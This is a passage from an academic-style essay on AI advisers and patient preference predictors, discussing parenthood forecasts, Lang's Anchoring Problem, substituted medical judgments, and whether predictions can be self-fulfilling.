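
Parenthood is a good test case because so many people have become parents. Suppose an AI system reads the records of 10,000 women from before they had their first child and estimates how likely each is to be glad she had one. Five years later, researchers ask the women whether they are glad. If about 80 per cent of those with an estimate of 80 per cent say yes, and the estimates of 30 and 95 per cent are equally accurate, the forecasts are reliable. A childless woman whose estimate is 30 per cent has then learned something important, even if she still can't imagine what being a mother would be like.

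Villiger grants, for the sake of argument, that the forecasts are accurate, but replies that the rational choice is still open because parenthood may also change what a prospective parent values. Aneri, for example, knew exactly how much she would value each job and still had to decide how much weight to give her present and later selves. No amount of data can settle that, because it is a question about how she ought to choose.

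This reply is convincing when the selves disagree, but not when they agree. If a woman mildly prefers to stay childless, and the system reliably predicts that she would regret having a child and be content without one, every way of weighting her present and future preferences favours staying childless. Even if this information was available in principle without AI, as Villiger could say, the woman could hardly have found thousands of similar women by herself. In practice, the forecast could let her make a reasonable choice instead of a guess.

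The test has its own weakness because it measures gladness. If most women would be glad whichever they chose, as in Harman's case of the young mother, an accurate system would predict gladness either way, which would not help them choose.

### Which of her values should an adviser serve?

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, discusses advisers that work from the user's own values instead of a fixed set of beliefs. He imagines an adviser that has one model of the user as she is and another of the person she would like to be, and gives advice meant to narrow the gap between them. But people change their minds about who they would like to be. The adviser can "drop anchor" and hold the user to the values she started with, or "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever values and aspirations she now says she has. Lang calls the difficulty of deciding between these the Anchoring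 Problem.

Suppose Nora tells her AI adviser in January that she wants to run a ward within five years. In June it reminds her to apply for a management course, and she replies that she doesn't care about promotion and would rather learn to pray. The adviser may have misunderstood her in January, her values may have changed, or she may still want to run a ward but be talking herself out of it because the course is hard. The last would be a form of akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement. If the adviser holds her to her January goal, it may nag her after she has found a vocation. But following her new preference may help her abandon what she cares about most because she is tired. Lang thinks a misunderstanding is fairly easy to detect, since Nora would say she had never wanted to run a ward, but a change of values and an excuse can sound exactly alike.

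He proposes that the adviser and the user reason together. The adviser might ask Nora why the ward no longer appeals to her, and whether earlier ambitions had also seemed too demanding before she achieved them. It should also give its own reasons for doubt, which she can dispute. Perhaps her diary was full of plans for the ward until she failed an exam. The more sudden, important and unexplained the change, the more explanation the adviser should expect before revising its models. It never vetoes her decision, and if the matter stays unclear, it leaves the models as they are and waits.

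Lang hopes this will protect users from "value hijacking", a term he doesn't define. He does describe a closely related danger, that an adviser trying to describe a person's values may end up determining them. People often trust machines more than they should, so if the adviser tells Nora that she is a contemplative at heart, she may believe it and live accordingly until it becomes true. He expects the risk to be greatest for people who are isolated or impressionable, or who consult the adviser constantly.

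Lang accepts that the proposal needs more work for people who have little insight into themselves or little capacity for long discussions. It also favours people who are good at explaining themselves. Callard's aspirants can't yet say clearly what they are after, so they may struggle to explain their change when asked, even if it is a good one. Lang mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. An adviser who knew only Huck's stated values would have asked him to explain why he had acted against them.

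Reasoning together also gives the adviser more influence. Lang suggests that, unless users choose otherwise, advisers should keep to factual claims and state them in the least biasing way. That is hard to do while asking a woman whether she is making excuses. And the adviser can't be neutral about how values change, because it needs a theory of how they change to tell a vocation from an excuse. Lang argues that users can't be free to revise that theory, since an adviser that accepted the revision would undermine the standard it had used to accept it.

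### Predicting what a patient would want

A patient who has lost the capacity to decide cannot argue with an adviser as Nora can. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no advance directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue.

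Relatives often misjudge what a patient would have chosen. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite a review in which relatives were wrong in about a third of hypothetical cases. Discussing the patient's preferences beforehand may not make them much more accurate, according to *I Wish I Knew*. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would use a large survey to relate treatment preferences to characteristics such as age and sex. Critics objected that what most women of a patient's age would want is not the patient's own view.

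Earp and colleagues therefore propose to train a language model further on the patient's own material, such as her emails, blog posts, health records and questionnaire answers. Such a model might predict that S, unlike most women of her age, would want the feeding to continue. They also want it to estimate how certain she would be and how involved she would want her family to be in the decision.

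The proposal is still largely untested. *Patient preference predictors revisited* reports that no predictor had reached clinical use 18 years after the first proposal. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, say they have not yet completed and formally tested a prototype of their own.

The nearest result comes from *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The researchers trained three models to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One used demographic data, another used information that health records are likely to contain, and the third added more about the person's preferences. They trained each model on part of the sample and tested it on the rest, rotating the parts. The best average accuracy was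 70.6 per cent, and all three models predicted more accurately than the participants' partners.

How impressive this result is depends partly on how evenly people were divided. If 65 per cent of them wanted resuscitation, a model that always predicted "yes" would be right 65 per cent of the time. The comparison with partners is more informative, but it covers only one yes-or-no question about an imagined emergency. The models also learned from survey answers, so the result doesn't show that a model could work out S's wishes from her emails.

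Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, doubts that a model trained on S's emails could help her family work out what she would want. If the emails state what she would want, her family can read them, and they will also see when she wrote them and whether she was joking. Training discards that information. If the emails don't state it, the model fills the gap with patterns from the general population and presents the result in her voice. Marchegiani prefers a system that finds the relevant passages and shows them word for word.

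Her dilemma may leave out the possibility that many small remarks, none decisive, together point one way. A model might combine these better than a grieving husband could. But he would still need to see the remarks to judge whether the model had found a pattern that wasn't there, so the search system is useful here too.

### Can a prediction decide?

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* distinguishes the question of what the patient would have decided from the claim that doctors ought to act on the answer, and even an almost perfect predictor would help only with the question.

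Funer and Hempeler argue that even a highly accurate prediction of a patient's wishes lacks the authority of an advance directive. They rely on Buchanan and Brock's view that directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". A woman who signs one makes a decision as well as giving evidence of what she wants. Similarly, a registrar who is certain that a couple will say yes still has to ask them, because saying yes is part of getting married.

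A prediction can have authority as evidence, but it doesn't have the protection we give to a person's decisions. The difference matters most when the patient can still speak. Villiger reports a suggestion by the bioethicist Schwan that a predictor might help justify overruling a competent patient whose decision goes against her deeper commitments. A forecast of her choice could then override the choice itself, and a patient who had changed her mind would look just like one who was making a mistake. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably.

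S is different because she never made a decision that a prediction could override. Her husband's view of what she would want is also only a prediction, and perhaps a worse one. But he has a recognised role in deciding for her, and he can weigh the evidence and be held responsible for the result. In their later paper, Earp and colleagues say their predictor should normally support relatives and doctors rather than replace them. Using it to settle the dispute between S's husband and her parents would need a stronger justification. Critics they cite think it should first be shown to be clearly more accurate than relatives.

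### Forecasting a preference and causing it

Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that a predictor could fill in a draft directive, which the person would then edit and approve while still competent. The person would then make the decision, but the draft could influence it. Suppose the draft matches what 70 people in 100 would have chosen unaided, and half of the other 30 accept it because it looks sensible. Then 85 people sign what the system predicted. The system seems 85 per cent accurate instead of 70, although its forecasts are no better and 15 people have signed something they wouldn't otherwise have chosen. It would be safer to ask people first, then show them the prediction and discuss any difference.

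Advice can change medical preferences. In *Impact of Large Language Model-Generated versus Clinician-Generated Advice on Resuscitation Preferences*, Yu, He and colleagues set out to test whether a language model's advice changes the preferences of patients with advanced cancer as much as clinicians' advice does. If the same system both advised these patients and predicted their wishes, it would partly be predicting the effect of its own advice.

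Predictions about life-changing choices are especially likely to be self-fulfilling, because the life a person chooses can change how she feels about the choice. If an assistant predicts that Nora will be glad she entered a convent, and she enters for that reason, years of prayer and company may make her glad. If it had predicted that she would be glad she stayed out, she might now be running a hospital ward and be just as glad. Since either prediction could come true, its success wouldn't show that the advice was good.

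Villiger describes a milder version, taken from Sharadin, in which people change much less than they would in a convent. A film service can improve its predictions by learning what viewers like, or by showing them the same sort of film until they like it. The service's records may look the same either way.

To tell whether an AI system is forecasting outcomes or helping to cause them, researchers could record its predictions for several hundred women considering religious life, show them to nobody, and wait six years. If the predictions distinguished the women who entered and flourished from those who entered and left, the system would have detected something about the women themselves. If predictions shown to other women came true more often, the system's influence would probably explain the difference. Neither result would show that a woman who would flourish in the convent ought to go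 there, since she might have flourished on the ward too.

Nora's assistant can therefore forecast each path for her, including how it would probably change her, and say how sure it is. Telling her which to take would also help choose the Nora who later judges the advice. If the two lives are on a par, in Chang's sense, Villiger thinks AI can help her commit to one, for example by producing text in which she finds a reason she is willing to make her own. Simply doing what the system recommends wouldn't count as a commitment. He also warns that a system couldn't tell from her behaviour whether she had made a commitment or had always had the preference. Someone who commits to tennis over football will choose tennis again next week, just as she would if she had always liked it better. The assistant might likewise record Nora's decision to enter as a preference it had detected, when she had created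 that preference by deciding.
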